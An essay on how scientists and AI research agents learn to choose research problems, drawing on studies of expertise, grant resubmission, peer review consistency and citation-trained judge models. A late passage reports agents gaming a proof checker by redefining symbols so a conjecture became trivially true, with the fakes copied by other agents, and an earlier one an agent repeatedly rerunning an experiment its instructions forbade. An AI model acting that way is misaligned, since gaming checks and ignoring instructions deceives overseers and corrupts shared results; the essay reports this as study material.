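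The Supervisor seems to have little way of knowing about dead ends. Apart from what it learned in training, its only experience is of the current run. Its records cover proposals, dates, requests to pivot and warnings, so they show whether agents kept their commitments but not whether those commitments were worth keeping. The Supervisor can do its job without this knowledge because Du and Chung have already decided that agents tend to give up too soon.

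That may well be right as a general rule. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their best ideas within hours, and a supervisor like Station's would have made them try harder. But they then spent days on weak negative results, and if they had proposed those as their research direction, the supervisor would have kept them working on those too.

The tests also favour persistence. Every question came from a successful paper, so there was always something to find, and the scoring did not penalise time spent on fruitless directions. A harder test would include questions that good researchers had tried to answer and abandoned, so that an agent supervisor would have to recognise when to stop a project.

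Station could start to collect the experience this requires. When a human supervisor stops a project, usually nobody learns whether it would have worked. But an agent whose request to pivot is refused by Station's Supervisor carries on, and 60 ticks later Station has a record of what it found. Over hundreds of runs, these records would show which kinds of projects that look hopeless tend to recover. A supervisor trained on them could refuse some requests and grant others, perhaps with help from models that rank experiments before anyone runs them.

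## Learning from one's own projects

Once researchers work without a supervisor, their own projects become the main evidence of how well they choose problems. Experience makes people very good at some kinds of judgment, but in other kinds it makes them more confident without making them more accurate.

### When experience produces good judgment

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, admired experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. They compared their views, expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what a person can observe now is reliably related to what happens later, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback,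 to learn those relationships.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Problem choice partly meets the first condition. The signs that a project is feasible are fairly regular, such as whether the laboratory has the equipment and someone who knows the technique. The signs that an answer will matter are less regular, and they become less useful once everyone can see them, because the field gets crowded, as Carter found with SV40. The value of an answer also depends on what other people go on to discover, which nobody can observe yet.

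The second condition is harder to meet. Feedback on a choice of problem takes years, and it never arrives for the projects a scientist decided against. It can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made the hunches come true. A scientist could similarly give a favourite project the best student and most of the budget, then take its success as proof of good judgment.

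Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professionals who gain skill with experience. The same review found that experienced personnel selectors and college admissions officers perform poorly. Choosing a problem, like choosing an applicant, requires predicting how something will turn out years later.

Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. Good feedback on short-term tasks can make people overconfident about long-term ones, and a mistaken intuition feels just like a sound one. A scientist whose experiments usually work may therefore trust their choice of problems more than they should.

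Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that come to mind at once, but a scientist can think about a problem for months. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* argues that the best experts stand out partly because they know when to stop and deliberate. Deliberation helps scientists use the evidence they have, but it can't show how a project they never started would have ended.

### How many projects it would take

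Even experts on statistics tend to misjudge how much evidence a comparison needs. In Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes for realistic experiments when they relied on intuition. It is therefore worth calculating how much evidence problem choice requires.

Suppose a scientist can choose problems in two ways, by following up surprises in the laboratory or by picking open questions from review articles. Surprises lead to a useful result 30% of the time and review articles 20% of the time. The scientist doesn't know these rates and wants to find out which way is better.

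By the usual standards, a test should see a difference where none exists only 5% of the time and should detect a real one 80% of the time. The number of projects needed for each way of choosing is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 30% and 20%, n is about 290, so the scientist would need about 580 finished projects. A doctorate provides one or two, and half a career perhaps ten.

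However, people can change their own habits on weaker evidence than a journal would require. The scientist could adopt whichever way has the better record so far, and toss a coin if the records are equal. The last column of the table shows how many projects of each kind the scientist would need for this rule to pick the better way four times out of five.

| True success rates | Projects of each kind, usual test | Projects of each kind, following the better record |
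|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | about 290 | about 26 |
| 40% and 20% | about 80 | about 7 |
| 60% and 20% | about 20 | about 2 |

A few projects can therefore show that a way of choosing problems is terrible, but they can't distinguish a good way from a slightly better one. If two ways have true success rates of 30% and 20% and each is used for five projects, the better way has more successes only half the time. The worse way has more 23% of the time, and the rest are ties.

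A scientist learns more from a project than whether it succeeded. Carter's yeast model, for example, left her wary of ideas that seem obviously good. One lesson like that may be more useful than knowing whether several more projects succeeded, if the scientist has correctly explained the project's outcome. But a scientist with one failed project can usually think of several explanations for the failure and has no other projects to test them on.

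So people have to rely on the judgment of mentors, supervisors and colleagues. Even a very experienced supervisor has to rely partly on other people's judgment. The largest laboratory that Dunbar studied had 27 postdocs and students. If each ran one project at a time, the head of the laboratory would need more than twenty rounds of projects to reach 580.

### Trying again after failure

Grant applications give quicker feedback than whole projects, because a rejected applicant can get a score and try again. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied all 776,721 applications that 139,091 investigators made to the US National Institutes of Health for R01 research grants between 1985 and 2015. They also studied start-up companies and terrorist attacks, and found similar patterns in all three.

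Applications typically improved over a run of failures, with the next-to-last attempt scoring better than the first, so success was not pure luck. But long runs of failures were more common than either luck or steady learning would predict, so not everyone learned steadily from failure.

Yin and colleagues compared applicants who eventually won a grant with those who still had no grant at least five years after their last failure. The two groups had failed about equally often, and among people with many failures, both groups' first applications had scored about the same. But the eventual winners took less and less time between attempts, and this difference between the groups was measurable early in the run of failures. The winners' scores also rose, while the other group's did not. The rise between the first and second attempts was too small to rule out chance, but the improvement over longer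 runs was clear.

To explain this, Yin and colleagues built a model in which an application has many separate parts, such as a budget and preliminary data. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version, whose quality is random, or reuses the best version from the last k attempts. If that best version scores x, between 0 and 1, the chance of a rewrite is (1 − x)^α. A larger α means the applicant leaves good parts alone more often.

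If α is 0.5, an applicant whose best budget scores 0.99 will still rewrite it one time in ten, and the new version will probably be worse. An applicant who looks back only at the latest attempt then loses the good budget. Such applicants lose good parts about as fast as they produce new ones, so their applications soon stop improving.

The threshold for steady improvement is considering k = 1/α past attempts, which here is two. An applicant who considers three keeps improving, at the same long-run rate as one who considers every past attempt. The time each application takes also keeps falling, and eventually halves each time the number of attempts grows eightfold. Applicants below the threshold work at least as much, but spend their time rewriting parts that were already good.

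Yin and colleagues did not observe which parts people reused, so the role of memory is an inference from scores and dates. Some applicants may have returned sooner because the reviewers encouraged them or because they had more help. The results still held when Yin and colleagues left out revised versions of the same application.

For problem choice, the model is most useful as a warning against discarding everything after a failure. Someone who leaves a failed project for an unrelated one may abandon a good method, or a good question that needed a different method. But the model assumes that people can tell which parts were good. A grant applicant at least gets a score and comments, while a scientist with a failed project may not know whether the problem was the question or the method.

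### Ways to get feedback sooner

Working researchers have suggested many ways to speed this up, based on their experience, but nobody seems to have tested them. Olah recommends asking a mentor to rate your ideas and noting what happens when other people try an idea you once had. Researchers who brainstorm have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so they can learn about many more outcomes from other people's projects than from their own. These outcomes will be skewed toward successes, though, because failures often go unpublished.

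Olah also suggests asking other researchers how they pick problems, and reading history to learn why some scientists pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. To avoid staying with a problem out of habit, researchers can spend a week or two every year or two listing the most promising directions and asking which they would choose if starting afresh. Olah calls these suggestions a rough note by someone who is "hardly an expert". Christian Szegedy, a researcher who responded to the note, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias.

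Some mentors in AI research advise newcomers to work first on the skills that get fast feedback and rely on a mentor for those that get slow feedback. Researchers may find out within minutes or days whether they designed an experiment well or interpreted a graph correctly, but they may wait months or years to find out whether they chose a good problem. These mentors also advise beginners to guess a mentor's answer before asking for it, and to write down what they expect before each result arrives, because a written prediction makes it harder to believe afterwards that the result was obvious.

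Klein's technique, the premortem, doesn't require any results. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. This can expose a weakness that everyone was too polite to mention, but it doesn't show how often projects with that weakness fail.

It isn't clear that practice with fast feedback improves judgments that get slower feedback. Kahneman and Klein's example of auditors suggests that it may not. Mattsson and Shibayama's survey of life scientists also suggests this, because it linked later novelty to early practice in forming questions, not in producing results.

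### Choosing which experiments to run

An AI agent can run far more experiments than a student, but it can propose far more than it has the resources to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used an existing language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to choose among the proposals. Despite the paper's title, they did not train the model on preferences or anything else. All its information about the project comes from its prompt, which includes earlier attempts and their scores.

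The agent, AIRA-dojo, works on machine-learning tasks by writing programs, running them and revising the best one so far. Normally it writes and runs one revision at a time. In this study it wrote 15 revisions, and the preference model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The agent ran only the winner and added its score to the record. Foster and colleagues used comparisons because they had found language models unreliable at predicting exact scores.

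In another version, an agent first had five minutes to run small pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data. The preference model then received those results as additional input. These pilots are much like early go/no-go experiments, except that their results are used to compare candidates rather than to decide whether to continue.

The test covered 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 24 hours on one graphics processor per attempt. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on the benchmark, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out.

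| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reading the code and earlier results | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reading them and running pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |

With either kind of guidance, the agent did as well in about 15 hours as it did in 24 hours without any. Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates each time and kept the best, without counting the extra hours, which scored 0.748. Choosing with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the gain that better selection could have provided. The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because a guided attempt beat an unguided one on a randomly chosen task about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was just above 50%.

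In separate tests on 1,000 pairs of candidates, the preference model did pick the better one more often when it saw more of the earlier attempts. Three leading models that only read the material were right between 65% and 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. Most of the gain came from the first five minutes, which supports the advice to test a direction briefly before committing to it.

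But when this agent starts its next task, it is no better at choosing, because the model hasn't changed and its record of attempts is empty again.

### How agents read their own results

The strongest models now use experiments more efficiently than human experts do, at least on small problems with a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave both the same eight machine-learning problems. A model or a person decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem. At least two of the 24 experts tried each one.

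Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, and the experts' pay accounts for most of the difference.

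The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An agent that mistakes noise for progress will learn the wrong lesson about which ideas work, and running more experiments gives it more chances to make this mistake.

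Jaffe and Sherburn also had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, much as mentors tell students to do. It needed about 28% less computing time to reach the same scores, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any improvement may not have come from the predictions.

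Older agents often failed to learn from their results at all. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine-learning papers, removed the new method from each, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 attempts. Its scores typically stopped improving after about nine hours, and another 12 hours didn't help.

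This agent tended to settle on one approach early and treat poor results as a sign that the approach needed different settings or more training. In one attempt, it wrote that its system was "in strong state" when the system's average score was about 17 and the older method's was 3,395. On one problem, more than 20 attempts all used versions of the same idea under different names.

Choosing a better idea wouldn't have been enough. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea behind the missing method, it still failed to beat the older methods, often because of faults in its code. Such failures are almost no evidence of whether the idea was good. An agent, like a beginning student, has to be competent at running experiments before it can learn much about choosing them. The models in TasteVal are considerably newer and make better use of a long time budget. Fable 5.1 improved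 its solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

### What agents remember

An agent can keep a complete record of its past attempts, so it should easily clear the threshold in Yin and colleagues' model. But it may not act on that record. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to train for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. This failed at least six times, even though the agent's instructions explicitly said not to test it again. The agent justified each repeat by arguing that circumstances had changed. A change in circumstances is sometimes a good reason to repeat an experiment, so the habit is hard to forbid.

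Agents can also take a past failure too seriously. In an example from *CaliMem* (2026), an agent tried a step called rebalancing, saw its score fall, and recorded that rebalancing generally didn't work. It read this conclusion before every later decision and never tried the step again, although another version might have helped. CaliMem therefore stores what the agent measured separately from what it concluded. The agent in *Epi* (2026) keeps any work it abandons and records the reason, so that it can return if the reason no longer applies.

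An agent's memory can also fail for technical reasons. The agent in *Organon* (2026) labelled past attempts by topic so that it could favour new topics, but on one task the program couldn't read the labels. Until the agent noticed the gap in its logs, it was trying to pick new topics without data on which ones it had already tried.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests more directly whether stored experience helps. After each task in a series about energy systems, agents wrote cards recording what they had learned, the evidence for it and when it might not apply. Before a new task, some agents received the cards from earlier tasks in the series, some received shuffled cards, and some received none. The relevant cards changed where agents started and how efficiently they searched, but did not reliably improve the final results. For one model, Sonnet, the starting score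 fell by 2.9 points while a measure of how quickly it converged improved by 25.6.

These findings are reasonably consistent. Earlier results help an agent choose its next experiment on the same task because they bear directly on that choice. Lessons from other tasks help less because the agent must first judge whether they apply, and that judgment also requires experience.

### Where more experiments stop helping

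An agent that completed one scored experiment an hour could collect the 580 outcomes from the earlier calculation in 24 days, or in about six hours with a hundred machines. It could then tell a 30% success rate from a 20% one, which no scientist can do from their own projects. Self-generated curricula also depend on fast feedback, because a learnability reward needs only a few quick attempts at each task.

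All of this requires outcomes that arrive quickly and can be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that could be scored reliably, usually in under ten minutes. Because they chose the problems themselves, TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick one worth solving. They also made versions of four problems in which the model never saw its scores or learned how the scoring worked. In these versions, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts the models were compared with had been able to see their scores.

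Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 usually held out part of its training data, but its results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Researchers usually have to build their own measures too, and a bad measure misleads them however many experiments they run.

It is even harder to measure whether a question was worth asking, because that depends on what other people do with the result. A hundred machines could have found telomerase sooner than Greider did, but the discovery alone would not have shown that the enzyme mattered outside a pond organism.

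## Feedback from the research community

Whether an answer matters depends on what other people do with it, and feedback about this reaches researchers at very different speeds. Questions after a seminar come within the hour, while peer review takes months. Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, by 28 May 2021 saw their first reviews on 3 August and got a decision on 28 September. The Swiss National Science Foundation needs about six months to judge applications to one of its main grant programmes. Citations build up over years, as do cases of other researchers adopting a method or extending a result.

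The responses also differ in content. A seminar audience can show that nobody sees why a problem is interesting, although polite listeners may keep that to themselves. Grant panels judge a problem before anyone has done most of the work, so their scores are the most direct feedback on problem choice. Conference reviewers judge a finished paper, so a rejection may mean that the question was dull or that the experiments were sloppy. Citations and reuse show what people found useful, but reuse is better evidence because it takes another researcher's time, while a citation can be a passing mention.

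Early responses from the research community are mostly forecasts of later ones. A scientist who drops a problem after a bad review is assuming that the reviewer can predict what the field will want. Several large studies have tested how well reviewers make such predictions.

### Two committees for the same paper

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report an experiment they ran while in charge of NeurIPS 2021. They sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, both committees accepted 99 and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew 118 after seeing their reviews. The committees disagreed about the remaining 203, or 23% of the 882. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random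 would have disagreed about 35%.

For an author, then, an acceptance is weak evidence. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. A rejection is more reliable, since the other committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers the first rejected. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, but 24 were unanimously accepted by one committee and unanimously rejected by the other.

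Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The last column of the table shows what random choice would produce.

| Papers the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or "spotlights" | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
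| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual choices | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| The actual choices and the best rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The committees agreed least about the papers they admired most. One chose 29 for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Young researchers tend to treat such papers as models of a well-chosen problem, but a different committee would have chosen mostly different ones.

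An earlier version of the experiment, at NeurIPS 2014, had a similar result. Its two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The paper splits each reviewer's score into the quality all reviewers saw in the submission, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that submission. After the correction for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

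Authors don't seem to judge their own papers much more reliably. In a survey for the 2021 conference, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Coauthors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

### Predicting what will matter

Two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, as Cortes and Lawrence illustrate with committees that accept the papers with the most references. They checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers by seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference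 may be statistical, because accepted papers have fairly high scores and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. But one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers also judged whether each paper could have a major impact, and these judgments predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite.

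Grant panels have a somewhat better record. The US National Institutes of Health funded 137,215 R01 research grants between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar publications, experience and institutions, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%. All of these projects were funded, so funding can't explain the difference. The panels apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs would not have shown.

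*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) uses the same data but reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Among the 102,740 grants it covers, all with scores in the best 20 percentiles, the score explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity.

Both results can be true. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43 citations, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 574 between grants. If productivity followed a bell curve, a score that explains 1% of its variance would identify the more productive of two funded grants about 53% of the time. An agency that funds thousands of projects benefits from this small advantage, but an applicant can learn almost nothing from the difference between two good scores.

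None of this shows how the rejected applications would have turned out. One small hint comes from the applications that the agency funded despite very poor scores, about 1% of its grants. These did better than their scores suggested, so the officials who chose them probably saw merit that the panel missed.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

If reviewers' mistakes were random, a scientist could average them out over a career. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for systematic mistakes. They worked with an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. The organisers randomly assigned about 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

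To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then counted how many of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores fell by about 2.7 points out of 10, roughly one standard deviation, from the least to the most novel proposal. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

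Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws, which would make their criticism both harsher and better informed. A scientist who presents an idea only to close colleagues may therefore get an unduly discouraging response, while outsiders may like the idea because they can't see its flaws.

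The result on novelty is less certain than the one on distance, because it rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores and researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues also say they can't rule out that very novel ideas are worse investments on average, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

If the penalty is a mistake, it probably affects what scientists work on. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists abandoned a third to a half of the projects that funders had rejected. Rejection therefore does correct scientists' choice of problems, but some may learn from it to avoid the problems that most need someone to try them.

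### What applicants gain without winning

Applying for a grant can change a scientist's work before any reviewer responds. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) studied 775 scientists who applied between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for collaborative projects. They matched the applicants with similar scientists who had not applied and compared the five years before the application with the five years after.

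They estimate that applying was associated with 43% more papers, in journals with a slightly higher average impact factor. The 43% comes from comparing logarithms, which gives a lot of weight to large proportional changes among scientists who publish little. The simple averages differ less. The applicants' average rose from 32.5 papers to 37.6, while the matched scientists' average stayed at about 30.5.

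Applicants also began to cite journals they had never cited before, including many far from their earlier subjects. More than half of the applications failed, but the unsuccessful applicants moved into new areas about as much as the winners did. Winning had no clear effect on how much scientists published or how often others cited them. It mainly made them more likely to write a paper with their co-applicants.

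This fits Mattsson and Shibayama's finding that time spent forming a question is associated with more novel work later. A SINERGIA proposal required a team to agree on a problem and explain why it needed several kinds of expertise, and the team kept that plan even if the proposal was rejected. Ayoubi and colleagues note that the programme requires little paperwork, so applicants spend most of their effort on the science. Applicants might learn much less from a grant that required long, detailed budgets.

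However, the scientists chose whether to apply, and those who already planned to enter a new field would find a collaborative grant especially attractive. Ayoubi and colleagues matched scientists on past publications and funding, which don't reveal such plans. They accept that this selection could make the true effect smaller than their estimate, but doubt that it could reverse the effect.

The applicants' papers also received about a third fewer citations per year than the matched scientists' papers. Ayoubi and colleagues attribute this to the applicants' move into fields where nobody knew them yet. If so, a scientist guided by citations would have concluded that the move was a mistake.

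### Training a model to predict citations

Citations are nevertheless the most plentiful record of what scientists have found useful, and an AI system can learn from far more of them than any person could read. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call their three-step method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

They collected 2.1 million preprints posted by the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

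In the second step, they trained a language model as a judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The judge is a reward model, meaning its predictions serve as the training score for another model.

The third step trains that other model, which they call the Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and writes a group of G ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea earns the share of its comparisons that it wins:

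r = wins/(G − 1)

In a group of four, each idea is compared with the other three. Suppose that idea A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats only D. The rewards are then 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and training makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The average reward is one half whatever the quality of the group, so the best of four useless ideas still earns 1. The Thinker learns which of its ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is worth pursuing.

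Before using the judge for this, Tong and colleagues tested it on papers it had not seen. They showed the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counted its answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times. The table shows the results for their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
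|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training only on computer science | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. The trained judge also improved on pairs of papers with closely matched topics and on pairs from the same faculty member, so it wasn't simply favouring famous authors or popular subjects.

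The tests left out close cases. In the first one, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A scientist choosing between two good projects usually faces a harder comparison. Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when even the oldest had been out for only about a year and a half. The 83.1% therefore measures how well the judge predicts early attention.

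Tong and colleagues trained the Thinker with a smaller judge, which was 77.3% accurate on the first test. Three leading language models compared the Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority chose the trained version's idea 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a language model's preferences, and citations added less.

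Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Language models both trained and graded the Thinker, so the results show that models rate its ideas higher, but not that a field would use them. The judge had also learned from abstracts of finished work, which report actual findings. An abstract for an untried idea can claim any result, and the Thinker may have learned to claim more impressive ones.

### What citations reward

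The citation judge estimates whether other people will care about the answer, which is roughly what a learnability reward lacks. It does not assess whether the work is feasible, and Tong and colleagues list feasibility among the things they left out. A proposer could in principle train on both the citation judge and a learnability reward, as Zhang and colleagues' robot combines learnability with novelty.

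Whether this would produce good problems depends on what citations measure. Pairing papers by subfield and date removes the advantage of a large field or an early start, but not the advantage of a fashionable topic within the subfield. When American cancer laboratories rushed into oncogene research in the 1980s, a new paper on oncogenes had many potential readers who were writing papers that could cite it. A judge trained on those years would have learned to recommend oncogene research, which was reasonable advice until too many laboratories were doing it.

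The Thinker is especially exposed to this because it always starts from an existing paper, and Tong and colleagues gave it only highly cited ones. It learns to extend work that is already popular and gets no practice in finding a neglected subject, such as Greider's telomeres in a pond organism. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss work whose importance emerges late.

People also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with the problem, such as clear writing or, as Merton argued, the author's fame. A scientist can discount these reasons. For example, if a colleague says that a paper did well because everyone in the field needed its software, the scientist knows not to conclude that the research question was good. The judge is given only which paper won, so it can't make this correction.

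### More papers than people can review

Any method that learns from a community depends on people still reading one another's work. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, and it kept up by increasing its reviewers from about 1,500 to more than 8,000. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no clear change between those years in how often its committees disagreed. But reviewer recruitment may not keep pace with submissions if language models make papers much quicker to write.

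A conference could discourage careless submissions by limiting how many papers each author may send, or by asking authors to explain their work in person. These measures would be less useful for judging whether a problem was worth solving, because an author can understand a proof thoroughly and explain it well even if nobody needed the theorem.

If submissions to a conference doubled and it accepted the same number of papers, its acceptance rate would halve and more authors would be rejected. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that its decisions would also become more arbitrary, so authors would learn less from a rejection about their choice of problem.

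### Automated reviewers

A language model can review a paper in minutes, which would reduce reviewers' workload and give an agent feedback while it can still change its approach. Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citations rather than reviews, and it still chose the paper with the better ICLR score in 88.5% of pairs. But a model that imitates reviewers also reproduces their limitations. A perfect imitation of the NeurIPS 2014 reviewers would have given the accepted papers scores that were almost unrelated to their later citations.

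Using one model for every review would also remove the protection that human committees get from averaging independent opinions. In Cortes and Lawrence's analysis, shared judgments of quality and personal opinion contribute about equally to a reviewer's score. If three people review a paper independently, their personal opinions partly cancel out, and shared judgment should account for about 75% of the variation in the average score, although the real committees were less consistent than this calculation implies. If one model writes all three reviews and has the same quirks each time, shared judgment still accounts for only 50%.

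Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since human reviewers will get some decisions wrong, it is better for their errors to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. An author whose paper one committee misjudges can submit it elsewhere, to different reviewers. If every conference used the same automated reviewer, they would all reject papers on an unusual problem that it undervalued, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the problem was bad.

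Agents can also respond to an automated reviewer by adding caveats, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations. Sometimes the only proper answer to an objection is to choose a different question, but a reviewer that sees only the finished paper is unlikely to suggest that.

### When the peers are agents

Some systems give agents a research community of their own, such as Station, which has an internal archive of papers. Agents get feedback much faster this way than they could from a human field, and when other agents build on a result, that is some evidence that the result was useful. But the agents often run on the same few models, so they may share blind spots. They also learn from whatever the community accepts, including work it should have rejected.

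The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating among agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a way to change what a statement's symbols meant, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the checking program accepted the proof. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents searching for good techniques then found the fake proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, some agents audited the fakes and warned the others but had no way to stop them.

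The warnings might have had some effect if the library had removed proofs after a successful complaint. It did not, so acceptance by the checking program counted for more than other agents' objections.

The agents that copied the trick copied a way to get credit, not a choice of problem, so the episode is only indirect evidence about research taste. But an agent that adopts a method because the community has accepted it might choose problems the same way, and a community of such agents could settle on whatever it accepted the first few times.

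## What careers reward and punish

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way of targeting particular genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. Capecchi got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) recounts that the project worked within four years, that the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice, and that he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

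If the project had failed, Capecchi might have learned something about choosing problems, but he might not have had a laboratory in which to use it. Career consequences can improve the problems that scientists work on in two ways. Scientists may learn from the consequences, or those who chose badly may leave. The second is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered or stayed in them, not from what they learned there. In both cases the scientists still working ten years later will have better records, so their records alone can't show which happened. Consequences may also teach scientists to avoid any problem that might fail, which is a less useful lesson.

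### The price of a risky problem

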